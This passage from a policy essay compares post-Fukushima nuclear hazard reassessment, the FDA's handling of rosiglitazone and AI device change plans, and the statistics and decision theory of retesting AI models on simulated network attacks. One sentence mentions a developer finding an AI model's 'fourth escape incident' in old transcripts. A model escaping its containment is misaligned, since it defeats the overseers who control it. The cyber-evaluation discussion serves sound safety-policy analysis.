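Suppose a plant's designers assumed shaking of 0.20 g at 5 hertz, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the new estimate is 0.27 g, or 1.35 times as high. In their earlier study, NRC staff had found that a ratio of about 1.3, combined with the updated hazard curves, separated plants with higher estimated risk from those with lower. This plant would probably be a candidate for further work, though the ratio alone did not determine whether a plant needed it.

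The letter allowed two kinds of deeper analysis. A seismic margin assessment estimates how much shaking analysts can be highly confident the important equipment would survive. A seismic probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often earthquakes would damage the core. For each strength of shaking, analysts multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that it would damage the core, then add up the results. Shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years and has a 10% chance of damaging the core contributes 1 in 100,000 per year to the total.

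The second step is a materiality test that an operator can't easily dispute, because it compares two curves. The rule of reason in environmental law instead leaves the value of new information to judgement. The fourth step did require judgement, but by then the NRC had comparable data from every site.

### How many sites went further

Operators in the central and eastern US had 18 months to submit new hazard figures, and those in the more geologically complex west had three years. The first submissions, in September 2013, were incomplete, so the NRC moved the deadline to March 2014 (NRC, 2014). World Nuclear News reported the first results in May 2014 in *NRC sets seismic priorities*, and later covered the revised list of October 2015 in *NRC updates earthquake risk analysis schedule*. The final row of the table comes from the NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation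 Status* (2021).

| Date | Result of the earthquake screening | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Central and eastern sites that submitted new figures | 60 |
| | Of these, covered by the original design | 16 |
| | Priority for in-depth analysis | 21 |
| | Need for in-depth analysis still undecided | 23 |
| By October 2015 | On the list for in-depth analysis, including western sites | 33 |
| October 2015 | Still on the list after a full review | 20 |
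| January 2021 | Completed a full risk assessment | 15 |

The NRC removed 13 sites in October 2015 because their recalculated risk was low to moderate. The number of remaining sites later fell, partly because the agency let Indian Point and Palisades postpone the work until after their planned shutdown dates.

Some evaluations went beyond screening but were smaller than a full risk assessment. Operators of 34 sites completed an expedited evaluation of key cooling equipment without waiting for the full assessment. The NRC also asked 49 sites for limited evaluations of particular questions, such as whether used-fuel pools would keep their water. These groups overlap because a site could do more than one type of evaluation.

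Flood reassessments followed a similar pattern. Operators of 45 sites completed focused evaluations, which dealt with intense local rain or showed that existing margins were sufficient. Operators of only six sites had to assess how the whole plant would respond to flooding.

By January 2021, almost nine years after the letters, the NRC had reviewed all the assessments it expected. The grading saved a lot of work, but the plants with the most to investigate necessarily finished last. The earliest full earthquake assessment, for Vogtle's older reactors, was due in March 2017, and the last ones were due in 2019.

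Plants kept running throughout the reassessment, and the NRC repeatedly concluded that this was safe after reviewing their interim evaluations. Before the accident, it had concluded that plants could run safely despite earthquake risk, partly on the basis of weak studies that operators did in the 1990s. Almost all operators reported finding no seismic vulnerabilities, but they used the word in very different ways. Although 70% of plants proposed improvements, most had not told the NRC whether they completed them. The agency's 2012 letter gave operators a common definition of a vulnerability as a safety feature that nobody had shown could do its job under the newly calculated hazard, which placed the burden of proof on the operator.

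### Ordering an analysis and ordering a change

It is easier for the NRC to require an analysis than a physical change, such as a new wall. For most information requests under section 50.54(f), it must show that the potential safety significance of the issue justifies the burden. To impose a new requirement on a plant it has already licensed, it must satisfy section 50.109, the *backfit rule*.

Under the rule, set out in the eCFR, the NRC can require a change only if a documented analysis shows that it would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the costs. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* describe two exceptions, for changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing rules and for changes necessary for *adequate protection*, the basic level of safety every plant must have. In either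 case, the NRC must document its reasons but does not weigh the costs.

Suppose a new calculation shows that a flood could rise half a metre above the door of a pump room. The operator has to report this and explain what it will do in the meantime. If the plant already complies with its licence and the NRC wants to require a permanent flood barrier, the agency must either conclude that the plant lacks adequate protection without the barrier or show that the barrier would make the plant substantially safer at a justified cost. If it can do neither, the operator may keep the door as it is, even though everyone accepts the new flood level.

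This separation makes it easier to start an investigation, because the agency does not have to know the answer first. Operators also have less reason to resist an analysis that leaves their licence unchanged. The disadvantage is that a finding can be correct and important enough to report, yet lead to no change at the plant. The balance between the two duties may shift, because in April 2026 the NRC was still reviewing its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025 (NRC, *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors*, 2026).

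### The vote of January 2019

The NRC began turning its 2012 orders into a permanent rule before the hazard studies were complete. The staff's December 2016 draft would have required operators to account for the recalculated earthquake and flood hazards in their emergency strategies. On 24 January 2019, the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement.

The final rule requires reasonable protection for emergency equipment only against events as large as those in the original design basis. This is an odd standard for equipment meant for worse events. If a site's new flood level is two metres above the old one, the rule allows the operator to store its emergency pumps above the old level but below the new one.

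The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, relied on the backfit rule. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*, they said they had supported only the provisions that the staff's analysis showed to comply with the rule. In their view, the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection, and a general requirement to plan for the new hazards would not make plants substantially safer. The new calculations used cautious methods meant for designing new reactors, so a plant that fell short of them was not necessarily unsafe. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) recorded that the NRC would continue to use the answers to its letters to decide plant by plant whether to change a licence.

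Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, called the decision "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators that NRC (2019) published. He wrote that the Commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection. Changes at individual plants were never meant to replace the general rule, and most of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and did not reflect recent data. The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, pointed out that the Fukushima accident had resulted from a failure to act on new knowledge about natural hazards.

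The two sides disagreed about what the Commission had decided in March 2015. Its staff had asked it to affirm that emergency strategies must cover the new flood levels to ensure adequate protection. Burns thought the Commission had approved this approach, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The majority replied in the revised text of the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016) that the Commission had never made this affirmation, because doing so would have obliged it to consider whether the public faced an imminent threat.

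That argument is hard to reconcile with what the NRC did in 2012. The agency justified its order for emergency equipment as necessary for adequate protection, but concluded that plants posed no imminent risk and let them keep running while they complied. It could have treated the new hazards the same way.

The majority had a stronger argument when it said that plants differ. A uniform rule could have imposed much the same work on a site where the reassessed flood level was barely above the old one and a site where it was several metres higher. But operators had not asked the NRC to abandon the requirement. By the NRC's own account, they wanted it moved to another part of the rule, with more freedom in how to meet it. A rule could have required every operator to protect its emergency equipment against the new hazard and let each operator choose the method.

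The money at stake was modest by the industry's standards. Power Magazine put the cost per site at about $1.7 million for the proposed rule and $110,000 for the final one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said operators had already spent more than $4 billion on extra equipment. The critics' strongest evidence was on flooding, where the Union of Concerned Scientists said roughly two-thirds of US plants faced hazards beyond their original design.

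The vote also cut some of the analysis short. Operators had been assessing whether their emergency strategies would work under the new hazards, but the NRC stopped expecting them to submit the results after the final rule. Its staff considered the strategies in other reviews where appropriate. The law separates the duty to analyse from the duty to change a plant, but a regulator has less reason to ask for an analysis once it has decided not to require the change.

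### Reviews every ten years

A plant can also become less safe through changes that are each too small to justify a new requirement. The expected flood may rise slightly while pipe supports age and engineers learn that a type of valve fails more often than they thought. The earthquake screening would detect none of this, and a backfit analysis might not show that fixing any one item would make the plant substantially safer.

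Many countries use periodic safety reviews to reassess their nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes international nuclear safety standards, recommends one about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards and examines its design, ageing, hazards, operating experience and management together. The review takes place without anyone first having to show that a particular finding is important.

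France requires these reviews by law. For the fourth review of the country's oldest reactors, the operator, EDF, had to compare them with the safety objectives for a much newer design, the EPR. The regulator then set conditions for running them beyond 40 years. The operator must both report how the plant compares and look for reasonable improvements, two duties that US law separates.

A periodic review every ten years can only supplement a duty to act on urgent findings, because ten years is too long to wait after an accident like Fukushima. The review is also a lot of work for a plant where little has changed. Its advantage is that it can begin without the operator or the regulator first having to admit that the old safety case was wrong.

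The US has no such schedule. The law of December 2011 requires operators to repeat their hazard evaluations only "when appropriate, as determined by the Commission". The NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* describes a continuing process that the agency has since set up for assessing new information about natural hazards. Its staff can now compare new earthquake data with a December 2021 report that records the hazard at each plant, without waiting for another disaster. But the process covers only natural hazards, so it does not replace a review that would consider a higher flood and an ageing pump together.

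## Medicines and devices: new safety information and planned changes

The NRC let reactors keep running while it found out whether earthquakes and floods threatened them more than their designers had assumed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), restricting it in 2010 because of uncertain evidence that it caused heart attacks. The agency lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after independent experts re-examined an old trial.

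The FDA reassesses a medicine when new information about it emerges, even though the drug itself usually hasn't changed. It reassesses medical devices, which increasingly contain AI software, mainly when their makers change them, and it can now approve some of those changes in advance.

### A signal from 42 trials

In several early trials of rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar, patients who took it had more heart and circulatory problems than patients on a placebo. In 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study of these risks, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of rosiglitazone's drug class. That study, called RECORD, was still running seven years later.

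In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, combining the results of earlier studies. They started with 116 studies and kept 42, all of which lasted more than 24 weeks, randomly assigned some patients to treatment without rosiglitazone, and had data on heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. Tanne's *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* reports that the trials included 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on other treatments or a placebo.

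If a patient's risk of a heart attack is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds in the group taking the drug divided by the odds in the comparison group. Nissen and Wolski found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. Because the whole interval was above 1, chance alone was an unlikely explanation. But the true increase in the odds could have been anything from trivial to almost a doubling.

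The baseline risk was about 6 heart attacks per 1,000 patients (0.6%), according to NEJM Clinician. An odds ratio of 1.43 would raise that to about 8.6, with a range of 6.2 to 11.8 across the confidence interval. The odds ratio for cardiovascular deaths was higher, at 1.64, but its confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included 1.

The evidence had several weaknesses. Nissen and Wolski did not have the original patient records, so they could not take account of when each heart attack happened. Many of the trials were short and not designed to study the heart. Heart attacks were also rare. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, in which the outcome was major cardiovascular events. Fifteen trials had no such events, and another 21 had them in only one group. In about two-thirds of the trials, patients in the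 comparison group were more likely to drop out. That left less time to observe events in that group, which could have made rosiglitazone look worse.

With so few events, the result can depend on the choice of statistical method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under other, arguably more suitable corrections. But it also notes that every meta-analysis of the drug pointed towards higher risk. *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of the trials, reports that the manufacturer's and the FDA's meta-analyses both supported the original finding.

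### Restrictions before an answer

At first, in May 2007, the FDA only advised patients taking rosiglitazone to talk to their doctors. In July, an advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. The FDA kept the drug on sale but later that year added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

RECORD's investigators responded to the meta-analysis by publishing interim results, and published final results in 2009. They had randomly assigned 4,447 patients to two standard diabetes drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea, or to rosiglitazone plus one of the two. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that after an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for the main measure, hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two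 groups, and 1 means no difference.

The table shows only the results for heart attacks. The second row is from another 2007 meta-analysis, which covered four trials with 14,291 patients. The measures differ slightly but give similar numbers when events are rare.

| Analysis | Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | Odds ratio | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| Second meta-analysis, four trials | Relative risk | 1.42 | 1.06–1.93 |
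| The 42 trials plus RECORD's interim results | Odds ratio | 1.35 | 1.04–1.75 |
| RECORD alone, final results | Hazard ratio | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |

RECORD's confidence interval for heart attacks includes both 1 (no effect) and 1.43 (Nissen and Wolski's original estimate). The trial was reassuring about cardiovascular risk overall, but it had too few heart attacks to show whether they were right.

It did not persuade them. In June 2010 they published an updated meta-analysis and concluded that rosiglitazone had "an unfavorable benefit-to-risk ratio", according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Their argument drew on pioglitazone, a drug in the same class. An earlier meta-analysis had found that patients on pioglitazone had fewer deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined than comparison groups (hazard ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94). If doctors had a safer substitute, patients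 would lose little from restrictions on rosiglitazone, even if the danger later proved unreal.

In 2010 the FDA restricted the prescribing and dispensing of rosiglitazone, while in Europe the drug came off the market, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*. Both regulators acted before the question of the drug's safety was settled, and they disagreed about how strict to be.

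### Re-examining an old trial

Without waiting for a new trial, the FDA asked for an independent re-examination of RECORD, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. Experts reviewed the trial's data and judged again which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. This could not add patients to the trial, but it could show whether the original investigators had misclassified events in a way that favoured the drug.

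A new trial would have meant giving some patients a drug that regulators suspected of causing heart attacks. It would also have been slow. RECORD's final results had come nine years after the European regulator asked for the study.

The re-examination confirmed RECORD's original findings. MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions* reports no significant difference between the groups in cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined. Patients on rosiglitazone had a lower risk of death from any cause. They had more heart attacks, but the difference was not significant.

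In June 2013, two FDA advisory committees recommended changing the restrictions, and on 25 November the FDA required the manufacturers to remove most of them. Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency's concern was "considerably reduced". The FDA ended its remaining risk programme for the drug in December 2015, more than eight years after the first meta-analysis (FDA, 2015).

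The FDA explained its decision by saying the data "do not confirm" the signal from 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). That is weaker than saying the data disproved it. Anyone who shared Nissen and Wolski's view could object that re-examining the same 4,447 patients was unlikely to settle a question the trial had been too small to answer the first time. RECORD also did not compare rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, a comparison that was central to their argument.

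The FDA's decision was still reasonable. The agency had to decide whether the evidence justified special restrictions, and the best available trial showed no increase in deaths. It did not need to prove that the drug had no effect on heart attacks. However, doctors could reasonably prefer other drugs given the evidence.

Re-analysing old data can only show what the original study was able to measure. Anthropic found its fourth escape incident by searching existing transcripts, because they recorded what the model had done. But re-scoring old hacking runs would not show a developer how the model would perform with tools the model lacked in those runs.

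### What counts as new safety information

When Nissen and Wolski published their results, the FDA had no general power to order more research on a drug already on sale. Congress granted it this power that September, effective 25 March 2008, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments Legislative Background*. The power is in section 505(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

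The trigger is "new safety information". The FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) sets out the definition, which covers information from clinical trials, reports of side effects, published research, the FDA's own monitoring system and other scientific data the agency considers appropriate. The information must concern either how well a special safety programme for the drug works, or a serious risk that the FDA has become aware of since it approved the drug, required that programme or last assessed it.

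The definition expressly includes "a new analysis of existing information", so it can cover work like Nissen and Wolski's, which involved no new trials. It depends on when the FDA became aware of the risk and, unlike California's environmental law, has no diligence requirement. A drug company therefore can't avoid the trigger by arguing that it should have noticed the danger before approval.

The test of materiality is whether the risk is "serious", and the FDA decides that. Under the EU Code, an AI developer first decides for itself whether a finding is material. An independent regulator has less reason than a developer to dismiss bad news, though the FDA has some, because a serious new risk may cast doubt on its decision to approve the drug.

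Once the FDA has new safety information, it can require the company to investigate, but section 505(o), as GovInfo publishes it, makes the agency consider cheaper sources of evidence first:

1. The FDA must determine whether existing reports of side effects and its monitoring system are enough to assess the risk.
2. If they are not, it may require a study, for example of patients' medical records.
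3. It may require a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, only if a study would not be enough.

These steps make proportionality a legal requirement. A trial can cost far more than a study of records and may expose patients to the suspected danger, so the FDA needs a reason to require a trial instead. The agency may also rely on evidence about chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, much as the EU Code lets evidence about one AI model count against a similar one.

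The company must give the FDA a timetable for the research and report regularly on its progress. If it misses the timetable without good cause, it breaks the law and may not ship the drug across state lines.

### Deadlines for changing a label

The FDA can also order a company to change a drug's label, and it does not have to wait for a study or trial to finish first. A warning can therefore serve as an interim measure while research continues. The procedure has fixed deadlines, all in calendar days:

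1. After the FDA notifies the company, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain in writing why the label should stay the same.
2. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussion, unless the FDA extends the period.
3. The FDA then has 15 days to order a change.
4. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes at most 30 + 30 + 15 + 15 = 90 days. The FDA can shorten the deadlines to protect public health. But the first period starts only after the agency decides that the information belongs on the label, and the law sets no fixed deadline for that decision. Anthropic's 30-day period for reporting on internal models likewise starts only after a decision that has no fixed deadline.

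A company that objects must give its reasons within the first 30 days. If it doesn't respond, the FDA can order the change immediately, without discussing the wording. AI developers in the US generally have no such duty.

The FDA rarely orders safety labeling changes. Its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 letters from July 2008 to March 2026, only five of them since the start of 2019. One likely reason is that a company gains little by resisting a change that the FDA can impose anyway. The fines are modest, at up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, but the FDA can also seek to seize the drug or get a court order against the company.

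If the same information applies to drugs from several companies, the FDA plans to notify them all on the same day and set a common end date for discussions, so one company's objections don't delay the warning on its competitors' drugs. The FDA publishes its orders but treats a first letter to a single company as confidential, so the public usually sees the new label but not the discussions that led to it.

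### When a device changes

Medical devices range from thermometers to software that looks for tumours in scans. Many reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to its intended use.

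Because of the word "could", a change may need a submission even if the maker expects no harm. The maker has to judge the change before making it, and a new algorithm that should detect more tumours could also raise more false alarms. Some AI companies' policies are weaker on this point because they require a developer to reassess a changed model only after concluding that it is significantly more capable.

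In the running example, the outside team got a higher hacking score with its new tools. Under a rule like the one for medicines, that score could count as new safety information as soon as the regulator learned of it. A rule like the one for devices would apply only if the developer planned to add the tools to its own product. The rule would then require a review before release, while the developer could still leave the tools out.

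The change rule does not cover an unchanged device that begins to perform worse. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images differ from the ones an AI device was trained on. The device's software would be the same, but its accuracy could fall. The FDA has separate rules on injury reports and recalls for problems with devices already in use.

### Approving changes in advance

The change rule is awkward for AI software because a maker may want to retrain it several times a year. If every significant update needed a new submission, the maker might keep selling an old version despite having a better one. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, as the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains.

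The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

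The methods are the most demanding part. An earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides them into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker must also link each planned change to the methods that apply to it, so the maker can't justify one change with an easy test meant for another.

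Caption Guidance is an early example of a device that the FDA authorised with a plan for future changes. This AI software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law had a section on such plans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan for software like this lets the maker retrain it on new scans. The new version must help users get a usable image in at least 90% of test scans and must do no worse than the old version for any listed group of patients. Under the plan, the maker can release a version that succeeds in 93% of scans and meets the second condition, but not one that succeeds in only 88%. If the maker wants the software to diagnose heart failure as well, the maker needs a new FDA review whatever the test results, because the plan covers only guidance for taking images.

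A plan therefore reduces the maker's paperwork, but the maker still has to test every update. It also sets the criteria for passing those tests before the maker has a finished product to defend. The EU Code similarly requires AI developers to list the conditions that would undermine their safety conclusions. However, the FDA has to authorise a plan before the maker can use it, while the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the developers' conditions in advance.

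However, a plan can only cover changes that the maker foresaw. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as Jha notes in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The plan's tests can also become outdated. If a hospital's patients no longer resemble those in the maker's test scans, a new version could pass every test in the plan and still work badly for that hospital's patients.

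## How large a finding must be, and how much retesting it justifies

The maker of an AI medical device can agree in advance that a new version must pass a numerical test, such as producing usable images in 90% of scans. A similar rule for AI models would work only if testers did enough runs to tell a real improvement from luck, but they do only ten runs in some of the most important hacking evaluations.

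### Three successes in ten attempts, then six

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results for The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

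The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are weak evidence of a difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how likely such a gap would be if the checkpoints were equally good and chance alone decided how the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts. The probability that the older checkpoint would get exactly three of them is C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960, or 15%. Adding the probabilities of all other splits at least as uneven, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. With the older checkpoint at 3 out of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 successes to reach that level.

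Statistical *power* is the chance of getting a significant result when a difference is real. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed to detect a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power is

n ≈ [1.96 √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

for each checkpoint, and Fisher's test needs a few more. With ten attempts each, its power is only about 12%.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never finished it. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger, and explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at the older checkpoint's results.

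The Cooling Tower result also matters because one genuine success disproves a developer's safety conclusion that a model *cannot* complete an attack, without any significance test. Statistical significance matters when the conclusion depends on how often the model succeeds.

Noise is also a problem in much larger evaluations. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be luck. The variation persisted even at a setting that should, in theory, make a model's answers repeatable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of agent and model by their average over three runs. When two agents used the same model, the weaker one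 came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

### Why waiting for significance can be a mistake

A p-value of 0.37 does not show that nothing has changed. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, their protocol for evaluating hacking agents, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) warn that a non-significant result from only a few runs may reflect low power, so they recommend reporting the size of the difference as well. For The Last Ones, the best estimate is a rise of 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60. That range includes no change, but also a rise that would make the model far more dangerous than the one AISI first tested.

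A rule that applies only to statistically significant gains also rewards developers for running small tests. A developer that made ten attempts per version would miss a true doubling like this one about 88% of the time, and would then have no duty to act. A developer that made tens of thousands of attempts might find a one-point gain significant, although nobody would restrict a model because of it. A sensible materiality test would therefore set the smallest gain that matters and require enough runs to detect it.

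The 5% convention limits false alarms without accounting for how much harm a false alarm or a missed finding would do. This is reasonable for a scientific journal, which can wait for more data. A developer should act on weaker evidence than a journal would accept, because wrongly ignoring a finding may leave a dangerous model in public use, while wrongly acting on one may lose the developer a few weeks of sales.

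A success rate can also understate the danger, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance. The older checkpoint's result was therefore already alarming, and for an attacker who can keep trying, the gap between the two checkpoints matters less than the doubled rate suggests. Retries usually help less than this, because some tasks remain too hard however often a model tries. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34% of tasks on a single attempt and 53% at least once in five, when 88% would be expected if attempts were independent. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off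 alarms.

### When a retest is worth its cost

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing evaluations around the decisions they inform. Decision theorists similarly measure a test by its *value of information*, the amount by which it reduces expected losses. A test can reduce those losses only by changing what someone does. The Supreme Court used an informal version of this idea in *Marsh* when it asked how valuable new information was to a pending decision.

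The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers in arbitrary units:

- The chance that the model is above a dangerous capability threshold is p.
- If it is above the threshold and unrestricted, it causes harm of L = 100.
- Restricting the model costs C = 10, whether or not it is dangerous, and removes the harm.
- A retest costs 2. It detects 90% of models that are above the threshold and raises a false alarm for 10% of those below.

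Without a retest, the developer should restrict the model if p is above 10%, because the expected harm of 100p then exceeds the certain loss of 10 from restricting it.

If the developer retests, it restricts the model only after a positive result. The probability of a positive result is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and each one leads to a loss of 10, which adds 1 + 8p to the expected loss. The probability that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.1p, and each miss leads to a loss of 100, which adds 10p. The total expected loss, excluding the test itself, is 1 + 18p.

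The value of the test is the loss it avoids compared with the better of the two untested choices:

- If p is below 10%, the developer would otherwise leave the model unrestricted, so the value is 100p − (1 + 18p) = 82p − 1.
- If p is above 10%, it would otherwise restrict the model, so the value is 10 − (1 + 18p) = 9 − 18p.

The first expression is positive when p is above about 1.2%, and the second when p is below 50%. Outside that range, neither result would change the best decision, so the test has no value. Its value peaks at 7.2 when p is 10%, where the two choices available without testing are equally good. Because the test costs 2, it is worth running only when p is between about 3.7% (3/82) and about 39% (7/18).

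The table shows the expected loss from each choice for three values of p.

| Chance the model is above the threshold | Leave it unrestricted | Restrict it at once | Retest and follow the result | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 10 | 3.4 | No retest |
| 8% | 8.0 | 10 | 4.4 | Retest |
| 60% | 60.0 | 10 | 13.8 | Restrict without waiting |

The developer should restrict the model if the chance of danger is above 10%. If that chance is 2% before the test, the test could still reveal a danger, but too rarely to be worth running. At 8%, a positive result would raise the chance to about 44% and a negative one would lower it to about 1%, so the result would determine whether to restrict the model. At 60%, even a negative result would leave a 14% chance of danger, so the developer would have to keep the restriction whatever the test found.

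### How better tests, delay and irreversible harm change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Retesting is worth its cost when p is between |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.7% and 39% |
| The test detects only 50% of dangerous models | 6.5% and 13% |
| The test detects 99%, with 1% false alarms | 2.4% and 73% |
| A tenth of the harm would occur during the test | 3.9% and 27% |
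| The harm is ten times as large | 0.3% and 6.5% |

Weak elicitation lowers the detection rate because testers fail to bring out an ability that the model has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. With a detection rate of 50%, a negative result is such weak evidence that retesting makes sense only within a narrow range of p, the probability that the model has the ability. Repeating the old test with the old tools may have no value at any p. A much better test is worth running even when p is 60%, because a negative result would be convincing enough to lift the restriction.

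Delay mainly lowers the upper limit. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the period over which the harm would occur, and the model stays unrestricted until the result arrives. A dangerous model then does a tenth of its damage even if the test detects it. This lowers the upper limit to 27%, above which the developer should restrict the model at once.

The developer could also restrict the model only while the test runs. This would cause a loss of 1, a tenth of the loss from the full restriction, and prevent an expected harm of 10p, so it is worthwhile when p is above 10%. With this option, the developer should test while the model stays available if p is between about 4% and 10%, restrict the model during the test if p is between 10% and about 38%, and restrict it without waiting for a test if p is higher.

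L should usually be much larger if the harm cannot be undone, as with deaths or stolen data, because a company can always lift a restriction later. If L is 1,000 rather than 100, a developer with p at 8% should restrict the model immediately instead of retesting first. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone either, so a retest is worth much more just before publication than just after.

### Why p and L are hard to choose

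Doctors have used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The paper derives one probability of disease above which a doctor should test a patient and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. People still disagree widely about where these thresholds are, even though medicine has far better data on diseases and treatments than anyone has on dangerous AI models.

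de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed estimates for tuberculosis, which is often fatal without treatment. When no further test is available, calculations suggest treating a patient whose probability of having the disease is above roughly 2% to 3%. Most clinicians said they would wait until it was 20% to 50%. One explanation is that they mind harming a patient with unnecessary treatment more than they mind harm from a disease they left untreated. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the threshold they gave by intuition was 52.5%.

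AI developers have a stronger reason to set the threshold too high than too low. A company pays for an unnecessary restriction itself, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. The calculation can at least expose this bias, because the decision to restrict depends on C/L, the ratio of the restriction's cost to the harm. A developer that believes there is a 20% chance of danger and still leaves its model unrestricted implies that the restriction would cost at least a fifth as much as the harm, which would be hard to defend if the harm is a successful attack on a power grid.

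Test results can help estimate p, at least when the developer defines the threshold as a score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model counts as dangerous if it finishes The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts, and that the developer initially considers every success rate equally likely. The chance that the model is above the threshold is then about 11% after 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 73% after 6 in 10. With the original numbers, the developer should retest after the first result and restrict the model after the second, even though the difference between the two results is not statistically significant.

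However, the threshold that matters concerns the real world. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, so p must also account for the difference between a simulated network and a hospital's. Two careful experts could estimate p at 5% and 40% from the same test results. Under the original numbers, the first would call for a retest and the second for an immediate restriction, but neither could justify doing nothing.

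### The size of the gain in the hacking example

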